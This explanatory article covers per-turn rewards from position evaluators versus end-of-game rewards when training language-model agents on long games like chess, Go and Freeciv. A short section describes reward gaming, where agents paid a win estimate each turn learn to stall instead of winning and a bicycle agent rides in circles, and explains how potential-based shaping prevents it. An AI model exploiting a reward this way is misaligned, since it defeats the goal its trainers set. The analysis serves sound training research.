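# Per-turn rewards from a position evaluator and end-of-game rewards in training language-model agents for long games

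## Why is a reward at the end of a long game hard to learn from?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting the program so that actions with good scores become more likely. Developers of large language models first used it with checkable rewards on problems that have a single answer, such as competition mathematics. They have since moved on to agents that take many actions in a row to browse websites, repair software or play games. Games are convenient for studying such agents because the rules are exact and a short program can check who won. They also isolate a difficulty common to long tasks. In chess or Gomoku (a board game in which the first player to line up five stones wins), an agent may make dozens of decisions but receives only one result, at the end of the game.

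### Turns, values and advantages

On each turn of a game, the agent reads a text description of the position, writes out some reasoning and names a move. A turn counts as one decision however long the text, and it can contain thousands of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods for language models, cites a software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or some 2,000 tokens a turn. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on text-based games and treats its full response as one action. This suits a game because the board changes only when the response is complete.

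The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in position $s$. A rollout is one game, or part of one, used as training data. The return from a turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the game. If the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, then the return from turn 3 is the same as the return from turn 39.

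*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of a position, $V(s)$, as the expected return when a given policy plays on from there. The return in any one game may differ from this value. With a win/loss reward, the value is the probability of winning. It depends on the policy, so the same position may be worth 0.9 to an expert and 0.5 to a beginner. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows the same policy. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that position.

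Suppose that in some position the agent plays a sound move 80% of the time and a weak move 20% of the time. It wins 50% of its games after the sound move and 40% after the weak one. Its average win rate from this position is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the sound move has an advantage of 0.50 − 0.48 = +0.02 and the weak move has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08.

### One result for every turn

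Given the advantages, improving the policy would be easy: make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The policy-gradient method does this with the update

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $J$ for the expected return and $T$ for the number of turns. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to change $\theta$ to make the action taken at turn $t$ more likely, and $A_t$ sets the size and sign of that change.

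The trainer does not know $A_t$ and has to estimate it. One way is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict values. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) objects that a critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. The alternative it introduced, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, drops the critic. GRPO plays a group of $G$ rollouts from the same starting point, collects their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and compares each with the rest:

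$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Every token of rollout $i$ then gets the same $\hat{A}_i$. If the agent plays eight games from one opening and wins three, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so $\hat{A}_i$ is +1.29 for each win and −0.77 for each loss. In a 40-turn win, every turn gets +1.29, including any blunder the opponent failed to punish. In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model on the puzzle games Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, and they attribute the trouble with outcome-only training in long games to giving every turn the same credit.

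Training a model against a copy of itself changes little, because each player still receives only one reward per game played. In the self-play method that Feng and colleagues build on, that reward is 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game. The trainer subtracts a running average, kept separately for each game and each seat, so that a player gets no credit for moving first.

The credit assignment problem is working out which turns caused the result. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it back to 1961 and distinguish two reasons why a result may come late. Sometimes an early action helps only if the right follow-up comes, as when an agent picks up a key and must later open a door with it. In other cases the early action has already settled the result but the feedback still comes only at the end, as when a lost game continues for thirty more moves. Many older methods credit the actions nearest the result,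 which in such a game are the wrong ones. GRPO credits all turns equally.

### Four hundred games for one move

Even so, the final result is not misleading on average. A weak move turns up in lost games more often than a sound one does, so over enough games the updates against it outweigh the updates for it. The difficulty depends on how many games that takes.

Suppose that at one point in a 40-turn game, a sound move would keep the agent's chance of winning at 0.5 and a weak move would lower it to 0.4. The agent still wins 40 games in 100 after the weak move, and each of those wins makes the weak move more likely. It loses 50 in 100 after the sound move, and each of those losses makes the sound move less likely. A single game therefore provides almost no evidence about which move is better.

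The result of one game has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of winning. This variance is 0.25 after the sound move and 0.24 after the weak one. With $n$ games for each move, the standard error of the difference between the two win rates is $\sqrt{0.49/n} = 0.7/\sqrt{n}$. For a gap of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, $\sqrt{n}$ must be 14, so $n$ is 196, or about 200 games for each move. Two standard errors is not a strict threshold, and even with these 400 games, the measured gap would fall below it about half the time.

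Language models play slowly. *LLM-Gomoku* (Wang, 2025) reports 28 seconds per move, down from 150 before the system scored candidate squares in parallel. At 28 seconds per move, 400 games of 40 turns each, played one after another, would take a little over five days, counting only the agent's own moves. At the older speed, they would take nearly four weeks. Running games side by side shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

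A perfect evaluator, one that always returned the true probability of winning, would give 0.5 after the sound move and 0.4 after the weak one, so the drop would show without further play.

The comparison slightly understates how useful the final result is, because the same 400 games also carry information about the other 39 turns, and a trainer who can restart from the position need not replay the opening. Other simplifications overstate its usefulness. An agent that plays the weak move only one time in five needs about 600 games for the same precision. Exact positions seldom recur in a long game, so the model has to pool evidence from similar ones. Most mistakes also lower the expected result by less than a tenth of a win, and the number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the drop. Detecting a drop from 0.5 to 0.45 takes about 800 games for each move, and detecting a drop from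 0.5 to 0.49 takes about 20,000.

### What more turns do

Longer games also make the policy gradient noisier, because its sum has one term per turn and the trainer multiplies every term by the same final result. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance this adds to the update grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the accumulation to a random walk and links it to a failure in which high variance makes the updates suddenly much larger and training collapses. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, did not prevent the collapse in the paper's experiments. If the variance grows linearly, a game four times as long needs about four times as many rollouts to separate any one turn's effect from the noise equally well. Each rollout also takes four times as long to play, so the total amount of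 play increases about sixteenfold.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the same action can lead to different final returns in different rollouts, and that this variance can grow exponentially with the length of the game. The variance of a plain win/loss result, scored 0 or 1, cannot grow this way because it never exceeds 0.25. But each move tends to matter less in a longer game, so its effect on the result is harder to detect against the same noise.

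When every step of a task has to be right, the number of rollouts needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.9 completes 8 steps 43% of the time and 40 steps only 1.5% of the time. *h1* (2025) derives that in such a chain the signal-to-noise ratio of the update is proportional to the number of rollouts times the success rate. An equally clear update would therefore take about 29 times as many rollouts at 40 steps as at 8. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) separately derive the same scaling in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, and in one simulated task they needed over 12 million samples to see a single success.

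They also measured the effect on a small language model, using synthetic arithmetic problems of adjustable length and a fixed budget of 400 million training tokens. With a reward for the final answer only, GRPO raised the success rate from 13.4% to 68.4% on problems of length 8, but only from 5.6% to 8.4% at length 16 and from 5.6% to 9.1% at length 24. The same model could do better on the longer problems, reaching 41.5% at length 16 and 19.1% at length 24 when Fu and colleagues gave credit for each segment that made progress along a reference solution. At length 8 the final-answer reward was slightly ahead, 68.4% to 65.2%, so its disadvantage does seem to depend on length.

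How well this applies depends on the game. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the game is close to a chain of steps that must all be right. Chess and Gomoku are more forgiving because the opponent also makes mistakes, and an agent that plays against itself wins about half its decisive games at any length. The milder growth, from accumulated noise and smaller gaps, probably describes these two games better.

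Evidence from agents performing tasks is more limited and more mixed. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents on success or failure alone, with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. With the 20-step limit, credit assignment was noisy and learning was slower, but the resulting agents were the best on sites that required exploration. Shortening the task to speed up learning can therefore make agents worse on such sites.

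### When a whole group wins or loses

GRPO also makes no update when the rollouts in a group all win or all lose, because every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is therefore zero. In a group of losses, the agent may have played some games well for 35 turns and others badly from the start, but training treats them alike.

How often all the games in a group have the same result depends on the win rate. With groups of 16, this almost never happens to an agent that wins half its games. If the agent wins one game in 20, about 44% of groups contain no wins, and if it wins one in 100, about 85% do. An agent facing a much stronger opponent therefore learns nothing from most of its games. When a group contains a single win, that game's advantage is +3.87, compared with −0.26 for each loss, so training strongly reinforces every turn of the winning game, including the lucky ones.

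The usual fix comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for mathematical reasoning. It keeps sampling and discards uniform groups until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding this filter, as the last of several changes, raised the score on a mathematics competition test from 42 to 50. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, very hard and very easy tasks are most likely to drop out, so training narrows to tasks of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that the filter makes poor use of the rare successes on hard tasks, and proposes giving them extra weight.

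### Two candidate remedies

One response is to keep the final result as the only reward and use it to assign credit to individual turns. A trainer can do this by choosing where to run rollouts, or by comparing games that reached the same position and then diverged. The agent is still rewarded for what it is supposed to achieve, but this requires more games.

The other approach is to give a reward after each turn, before the result is known, using an evaluator (any model, engine or solver that estimates how good a position is). Wang did this in Gomoku because whole games took too long. Wang and colleagues did it with puzzle solvers and also kept the win/loss reward. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes a general move towards step-level credit as tasks get longer. In the example above, an evaluator can provide in one turn the information that took 400 games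 to get, if its estimates of 0.5 and 0.4 are correct.

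## Where do win estimates come from, and how accurate are they?

An evaluator can replace hundreds of games only if its estimates are accurate, and for most games nobody can compute the true values. In principle, every position in a game without chance or hidden information has an exact value under perfect play, which a program could find by working back from all the possible endings. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), who introduced the program AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimated the number of move sequences at about $b^d$, where $b$ is the number of legal moves in a position and $d$ is the length of the game. They used $b = 35$ and $d = 80$ for chess, which gives more than $10^{123}$ sequences, and $b = 250$ and $d = 150$ for Go, which gives nearly $10^{360}$.

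Exact solvers therefore work only on small problems, such as the puzzle games that Wang and colleagues used, or chess endgames with few pieces. Programmers have built tablebases that list the outcome of every position in those endgames. Haque (2021) used them as ground truth to check how well Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, plays endgames. But even an exact value assumes perfect play by both sides, so a tablebase lists a drawn position as a draw even if most players would lose it.

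### Search engines

A search engine looks ahead through many continuations, scores the resulting positions with a fast evaluation function, and carries the best line's score back to the current position. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, gives this score in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), though the unit no longer has much to do with pawns. By Stockfish's definition, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means equal chances for both sides and an almost certain draw.

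The developers get this link between score and result by fitting a curve to games that Stockfish plays against itself. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) describes the first version, which used the score and the move number. Its win rates matched the games closely, especially between 5% and 95%. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) describes the latest refit, which uses 109 million positions from two million games between nearly equal versions of the engine and takes the remaining material into account. The refit changed a displayed score of +0.78 to about +1.00 without changing how the engine plays. A trainer who converts displayed scores into rewards with a fixed formula would therefore get different rewards after upgrading the engine.

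A post in the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* defines a win estimate of this kind as the share of positions with certain characteristics, drawn from a fixed collection of games, that ended in a win. The estimate therefore depends on which characteristics and which games are used. The table below compares the win estimates that two curves give for the same displayed score. The first is the refitted Stockfish curve at its reference amount of material, $P(\text{win}) = 1/(1+e^{(1-x)/0.199})$ for a score of $x$ pawns. The second is a formula from the chess site Lichess, based on games between people.

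| Displayed score | Engine games: win / draw | Engine games: expected result (draw = ½) | Human games: expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% / 98.7% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% / 92.4% | 54% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 50% / 50% | 75% | 59% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% / 7.5% | 96% | 63% |

Raising the evaluation from +1.00 to +1.50 adds 21 points to the expected result in engine games and 4 in human games. A language-model agent in training plays like neither group, so neither group's results give the agent's chance of winning.

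For Go, the usual engine is KataGo, which combines a neural network with search. It estimates both a player's win rate and their score lead, which is the predicted winning margin in points.

### Networks trained on results and engine labels

A value network estimates a game's result from the position alone, without search. Training uses positions from finished games and reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the actual result. The average result of similar positions minimises this error, so with enough games the network learns the expected result.

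When Silver and colleagues built AlphaGo, they found that training data for a value network should be measured in games rather than positions. They first trained the network on complete human games, and its error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network had memorised the games. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that AlphaGo's policy played against itself, and the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. One evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as playing many games to the end with the same policy, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

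Designers can also train an evaluator to copy an engine's scores instead of learning from game results. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human chess games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. They converted the scores into win percentages with the Lichess formula, which gave 15.3 billion labelled moves. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict which of 128 equal bins each percentage falls into. When it plays the move with the highest estimate, the network solves 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) later used the network's estimates as rewards for a language model.

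Where no strong engine exists, researchers can fit a smaller model to recorded games. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for the empire-building game Civilization V, to compare language-model agents over games of hundreds of turns. Its models estimate each of the eight players' chances of winning from 23 features of the current turn, such as technologies, cities, food and military strength. Like AlphaGo's first value network, they learn from many positions of the same game. However, Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested each model only on games outside its training set, so memorising results could not improve its score.

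The reported Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the result (1 or 0). Giving every player a one-in-eight chance scores 0.109. A model using only the in-game score reaches 0.088, and the best models, using all the features, reach 0.079. A randomly chosen position of an eventual winner gets a higher estimate than one of a loser 82.5% of the time with the in-game score alone, and 86.5% of the time with the best models. Most of this modest gain comes from games won without conquest, where the winner often doesn't lead on in-game score. In 26.5% of games, the player with the strongest estimates over the whole game didn't win. This isn't necessarily an error in the model, because a player can be ahead for most of a game and still lose.

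### Language models as evaluators

The easiest evaluator to set up is a general language model prompted to say who is winning. Small models do this badly in chess. Hwang and colleagues asked three of them, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to pick the better of two moves, and the instruction-tuned versions were right 52% to 54% of the time. Given a position and one to five moves, none of them ever wrote the resulting position correctly, so they probably weren't keeping track of the board at all.

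Training on games helps language models estimate their chances of winning. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, the language model evaluates positions during a search without an outside engine, and the search makes it play considerably better.

But a tuned model can still err consistently in one direction. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tuned a Go-playing language model on KataGo's win rates and then tested it on pairs of moves. When one move was plainly bad, the model ranked the pair correctly 90% to 97% of the time. They also built positions around atari, a move that threatens to capture stones on the next turn. In one set, the tempting move looked like atari but wasn't, and KataGo gave it an average win rate of 4.6%, against 48.6% for the alternative. The model ranked these pairs correctly only 19.5%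 of the time. When the atari was real but the opponent could safely ignore it, the model was right 46.7% of the time. These percentages cover only the roughly 9% of pairs in which the model put one move above 50% and the other below, so they describe only its clearest preferences. Random errors would still leave accuracy near 50%, so the 19.5% result shows an evaluator bias, meaning that the model overrates a whole kind of position.

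### Calibration, error and ranking

"Accurate" can mean at least three things for a win estimate. An evaluator is calibrated if its estimates match how often the player wins, so that the player wins 70% of the positions it rates at 70%. Its pointwise error is the average distance between its estimate and the true value. Its ranking accuracy is how often it rates the better of two positions higher. An evaluator can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

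Four hypothetical positions have true win probabilities of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The first two result from the weak and the sound move, respectively, in the earlier 40-turn example.

| Evaluator | Estimates | Average error | Calibrated overall? | Sound move minus weak move (truth: +0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.10 | yes | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.20 | no | +0.10 |
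| Noisy | 0.47, 0.43, 0.63, 0.67 | 0.05 | right on average | −0.04 |

The constant evaluator is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing a move. The pessimistic evaluator has the largest error, but it ranks all four positions correctly and gets the differences between them right. The noisy evaluator has the smallest error, but its estimates favor the weak move.

The order in which an evaluator ranks positions matters because trainers often reward the agent with the change in the win estimate from one turn to the next. Two moves from the same position share the same starting estimate, so the difference between their rewards depends only on the estimates for the positions that follow. A constant offset in the estimates cancels out, but if the evaluator ranks those two positions in the wrong order, the agent gets more reward for the worse move. The sizes of the gaps between estimates matter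 too, since an evaluator that ranks perfectly but keeps every estimate between 0.50 and 0.51 gives very small rewards.

Ranking positions is hard when their values are close. If an evaluator's errors are independent between positions, with a standard deviation of 0.05, it orders two positions 0.10 apart correctly about 92% of the time. For a gap of 0.02, this falls to 61%. Errors in neighbouring positions often have the same sign and partly cancel in the comparison, so actual accuracy may be higher.

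The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues show the same contrast. The team measured ranking on a smaller version with 9 million parameters, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ordering of the legal moves and 0 for a random one. The network scored only 0.26, although it found Stockfish's top move in 63% of positions and solved 83% of the puzzles. This is probably because most legal moves in a position are about equally good or equally bad, so their order is mostly noise, while a puzzle has one move that stands out. An agent that is still choosing among mediocre moves needs those moves ranked correctly, which is where the network is least accurate.

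### Saturation

Win estimates also stop distinguishing between moves once a game is nearly decided. In the data that Chen, Deng and Paullada used for tuning, 45.2% of KataGo's win-rate labels were below 1% or above 99%. In such a position, a player can lose many points of territory with no visible change in the estimate. When the researchers built their test, they compared score leads first to check which of two moves was better.

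The Lichess formula flattens in the same way. Losing a pawn's worth of evaluation lowers the win estimate by about 9 percentage points from an even score, but by only one point from +10.00. Ruoss and colleagues also mapped every forced mate to 100%, and with 128 bins, every score above roughly +13 lands in the top bin. Because a mate in three and a mate in five received the same estimate, their program sometimes played indecisively in won positions and occasionally drew or lost from them. They fixed this by consulting Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

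Between strong players, moves that barely change a saturated win estimate also make almost no difference to the result, so saturation isn't exactly an error. But a beginner can lose a position that Stockfish would win 99 times in 100, and would learn little about how to finish the game from an estimate that stays at 99%.

### Scoreboard traps

The score that many games display during play is sometimes misleading as an evaluator. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The paper mainly studies Freeciv, an open-source relative of Civilization in which four players spend up to 120 turns building cities, researching technologies and fighting. It calls a pair of positions a scoreboard trap if the one with the higher visible score leads to a worse final result.

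They estimated each position's outcome by saving the position, having a computer player finish the game from it several times, and averaging the results. In Freeciv, the game's built-in bots played eight replays. They kept only pairs whose average results differed by more than twice the standard error, so the rates below exclude pairs with closer results.

| Game | Visible score | Share of pairs that are traps |
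|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | lead in the race to bring pieces home | 8% |
| Catan | public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | material | 16% |
| Hearts | penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv | in-game score | 26% |
| 2048 | running score | 31% |
| Go (9 × 9 board) | area count | 39% |
| Othello | disc lead | 68% |

In Othello, the disc count is wrong in more than half of pairs, while a score with no information about the result would be wrong in 50%. These error rates depend on who plays the positions out. Most of these players were weak, and in Hearts they moved at random.

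In Freeciv, traps are most common early in the game, when a player who invests in growth falls behind on score for a while. The share of pairs that are traps falls from 55% in the first tenth of a game to 8% in the final tenth. In small-board Go, the share peaks at 58% near the middle of the game.

### A judge trained on replayed games

Liu and colleagues then trained an evaluator on the replays. This 7-billion-parameter language model reads text descriptions of two Freeciv positions and predicts which will end with the higher score for a given player. Each description lists every player's score and the given player's gold, technologies, cities and units. The training set had 10,800 pairs, labelled with the results of bot replays and of the agent's own games.

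The judge was right on 77.5% of trap pairs from games outside the training set. Six untuned models, including GPT-6 Astra and the judge's base model, were right on 26% to 34% of trap pairs. They were right on 77% to 82% of the other pairs, so they seem mostly to have followed the visible score. Adding a warning to the prompt that the score can mislead raised the larger models' accuracy on trap pairs to only 32% to 38%.

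Accuracy on traps alone is biased against the visible score, which gets 0% on them by definition. Weighting trap and ordinary pairs by Freeciv's 26% trap rate gives a fairer comparison. The judge, which is right on 87.8% of ordinary pairs, would be right on about 85% of all pairs, compared with 74% for the visible score and 69% for GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model.

Four of five untuned models scored below 50% on chess traps, as did two of five on Othello traps. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on traps in both games, with 60% in chess and 81% in Othello, but it scored only 68% and 49% on the ordinary pairs. It seems to have partly favored answers that contradict the visible score. That helps in Othello, where most pairs are traps. In chess, GPT-5.6 Sol would be right on about 66% of all pairs, while counting material would be right on 84%.

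The judge's advantage over an untuned model might have come from the extra training or from what the labels contained. To separate the two, the authors trained two judges on the same 3,592 pairs, one using replay results as labels and the other using GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions. The replay-labelled judge got 61.0% of trap pairs right. The opinion-labelled judge got 39.1%, not much better than Sol's own 33.0%, so it had learned Sol's mistake along with everything else. Each judge was trained only once, and the margins of error are wide (48% to 68% for the first and 24% to 48% for the second), but the gap was about as large when each judge was compared at its best point in training.

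They also trained a more conventional value model, from the same base, to predict a position's final score directly. It scored 52.0% on traps, which is chance, while the pairwise judge scored 68.8% on the same pairs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with results on its training positions but only 0.16 on new ones, so it had overfitted, much as AlphaGo's first value network did. It was trained on only 2,583 labelled positions, and on a second set of Freeciv rules the two models were about equal on traps (62.2% and 59.2%). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether comparing pairs is better in general or only when there is little data. Under the second set of rules, which were unfamiliar to the judge, its lead over the best untuned model (48.8%) was also too small to rule out chance.

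### Why the visible score still ranked games better

In the games that the agents played during training, the visible score was better than the judge at ranking positions by the agent's final score, at every stage of the game. To compare the two, Liu and colleagues turned the judge's choices into a single number for each position by comparing that position with a few reference positions whose final scores they knew. The table gives the rank correlations for two training runs, where 1 is a perfect ordering, and the trap rates in the agents' games.

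| Turns | Judge: rank correlation | Visible score: rank correlation | Traps, games from different starts | Traps, games from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.34–0.36 | 30% | 23% |
| 30–49 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.64–0.65 | 11% | 18% |
| 50–69 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.78 | 4% | 22% |
| 70–89 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.86–0.87 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 to the end | 0.74–0.79 | 0.92–0.98 | 1% | 7% |

The judge had a smaller pointwise error than the visible score for most of the game. In turns 10 to 29, its typical error was 8 to 10 points, compared with 15 or 16 for the visible score. The visible score is always too low early on because players keep gaining points, but as with the pessimistic evaluator above, being too low everywhere doesn't harm the ranking.

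The frequency of traps, the pairs that the visible score ranks wrongly, explains much of the conflict with the 77.5% figure. If the judge is right on 77.5% of traps and 87.8% of other pairs, it is more accurate than the visible score only when traps make up more than about 14% of pairs. Across games from different starts, traps are rarer than that from turn 30 onwards, so the visible score should be more accurate there, and it is. Some players begin on better land, lead early and stay ahead, which makes the visible score look like a good predictor.

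When two games begin from the same start, that luck is the same for both, and the differences come from how the agent played. Traps make up 18% to 22% of these pairs between turns 30 and 69, enough to give the judge an edge. Same-start comparisons also matter most in training, which aims to find out which decisions were better. In games that began at turn 40, the judge's estimates explained 24% to 26% of the variation in final scores beyond what the visible score explained, compared with 2% to 11% in games that began at other points. Agents trained with the judge also improved most in games that began at turn 40.

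This account has two gaps. The paper reports how common traps are between games from the same start, but not how often the judge gets those pairs right. The account also doesn't explain why the judge's ranking of the agents' positions is hardly better than random in turns 10 to 29, when traps are frequent by either count and the judge should do well.

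## How does a win estimate become a reward, and does winning remain the goal?

To reward each turn, trainers must convert the evaluator's scores for positions into scores for turns. They can do this in several ways, some of which teach the agent to do something other than win, even when every estimate is correct.

Let $\Phi(s)$ be the evaluator's estimate of the agent's chance of winning from position $s$. The agent takes turn $t$ in position $s_t$ and makes its next decision in position $s_{t+1}$. The result $R$ is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Four main methods convert the win estimate into a reward.

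| What the trainer pays | Score for turn $t$ | Do later scores count towards this turn? |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate itself | $\Phi(s_{t+1})$ | yes |
| The change in the estimate | $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ | yes |
| The estimate for the chosen move | $\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t)$ | no |
| A weighted sum | $\alpha f_t$ plus the final result, where $f_t$ is one of the scores above | varies |

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the estimate and its change as rewards in a locomotion task, and calls them direct and potential-based reward shaping.

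A trainer who scores only the chosen move treats each turn as a separate one-move game. Hwang, Lee and colleagues trained their chess model this way. The agent gets the highest score by always choosing the move the evaluator rates highest, and training never uses the game's actual result. If the estimates are exact for perfect play, this is also the best way to win. If they are exact for games finished by some weaker player (the continuation player), the top-rated move is at least as good as the one that player would choose, but may not be the best.

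### Paying an agent to wait

Suppose the agent is in a position valued at 0.9 and can either win immediately or make a harmless move that leaves the position unchanged. The next table shows the agent's total undiscounted reward.

| Line of play | Paid the estimate | Paid the change |
|---|---|---|
| Win now | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wait ten turns, then win | 10 | 0.1 |
| Wait a hundred turns, then lose | 90 | −0.9 |

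If the reward each turn is the estimate itself, the agent earns 0.9 for every turn it delays, so it does better by waiting and losing than by winning. The estimate of 0.9 is correct each time, but the trainer rewards the same position repeatedly. If the reward is instead the change in the estimate, the agent earns nothing for waiting, and both winning lines earn the same.

Discounting doesn't solve the problem. Trainers often multiply a reward $k$ turns away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Waiting forever is then worth $0.9/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.1. Trainers normally use values close to 1, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ waiting forever is worth 90. Adding the final result to the estimates doesn't help much either. If the trainer gives a reward of 1 for a win and $\alpha$ times the estimate for every unfinished position,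 then at $\gamma = 0.99$ waiting forever is worth more than winning once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011.

The rules of most games limit how long a player can delay the end. A Gomoku board fills up, and a chess player can claim a draw after enough repetition. But the agent can still delay within those limits, and 20 extra turns add as much reward as 18 wins. In a game of fixed length, such as the 120-turn Freeciv games, the agent can't delay the end, but it gets more reward from an early lead than from a late one because the trainer rewards the lead on every turn it lasts.

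### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that paying for changes leaves the best policy unchanged. Their theorem covers any number attached to a position, which they call a potential, and a win estimate is one example. To the game's ordinary reward $r_t$ the trainer adds

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The proof adds up these bonuses over a game of $T$ turns:

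$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice. Turn $t$ adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$, and turn $t+1$ subtracts the same amount. If the final position has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The starting position doesn't depend on anything the agent does, so every policy loses the same amount and the order of the policies stays the same. The same sum starting from a later position $s$ gives

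$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s),$$

where $Q'$ is the action value with the bonus. All actions in a position lose the same amount, so the best action with the bonus is also the best one without it.

Without the subtraction, an agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, recounts how a bicycle-riding agent that was rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles. With a potential, the agent would have lost exactly as much reward by riding away as it earned by riding back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that individual steps around a loop may still earn positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

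Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of this kind other than a potential difference changes the best policy in some game. A trainer who knows nothing about a game's rules or rewards can therefore be sure of preserving the best policy only by using potential differences. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to a much smaller set of possible rules. Another bonus may still be harmless in a particular game. For instance, a fixed bonus per turn doesn't change the best policy when every match lasts the same number of turns.

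### When the guarantee fails

The discount factor in the bonus has to match the one that the trainer uses to add up rewards. If the trainer discounts by $\gamma$ but pays the plain change $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, the sum, with a final potential of zero, is

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

The second term rewards the agent for being in good positions, as in the waiting example, at a rate of $1-\gamma$. Suppose the estimate is 0.9, but the agent can finish the game only by an attack that works half the time. Attacking gives an average reward of $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$. With the plain change, waiting forever gives 0, so the agent prefers to wait. With the matching discount and $\gamma = 0.99$, each turn of waiting gives −0.009, for a discounted total of −0.9, so the agent attacks. A trainer who doesn't discount can use the plain change safely only if every game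 ends, because the agent keeps the reward for its current potential until then.

The second condition is that the potential must be zero at the end of the game. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treats this condition as a later addition to the 1999 theorem, which it states for discounted tasks that continue indefinitely. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that each turn subtracts the potential added by the previous turn, but no turn follows the last one to subtract any potential that remains.

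A trainer can give the result as a reward and set the final potential to zero, even though a won position should have an estimate of 1. The trainer can instead give no separate reward for the result and set the final estimate to the result. Without discounting, the last turn's reward is $R - \Phi(s_{T-1})$ either way, which is the 0.1 in the table above.

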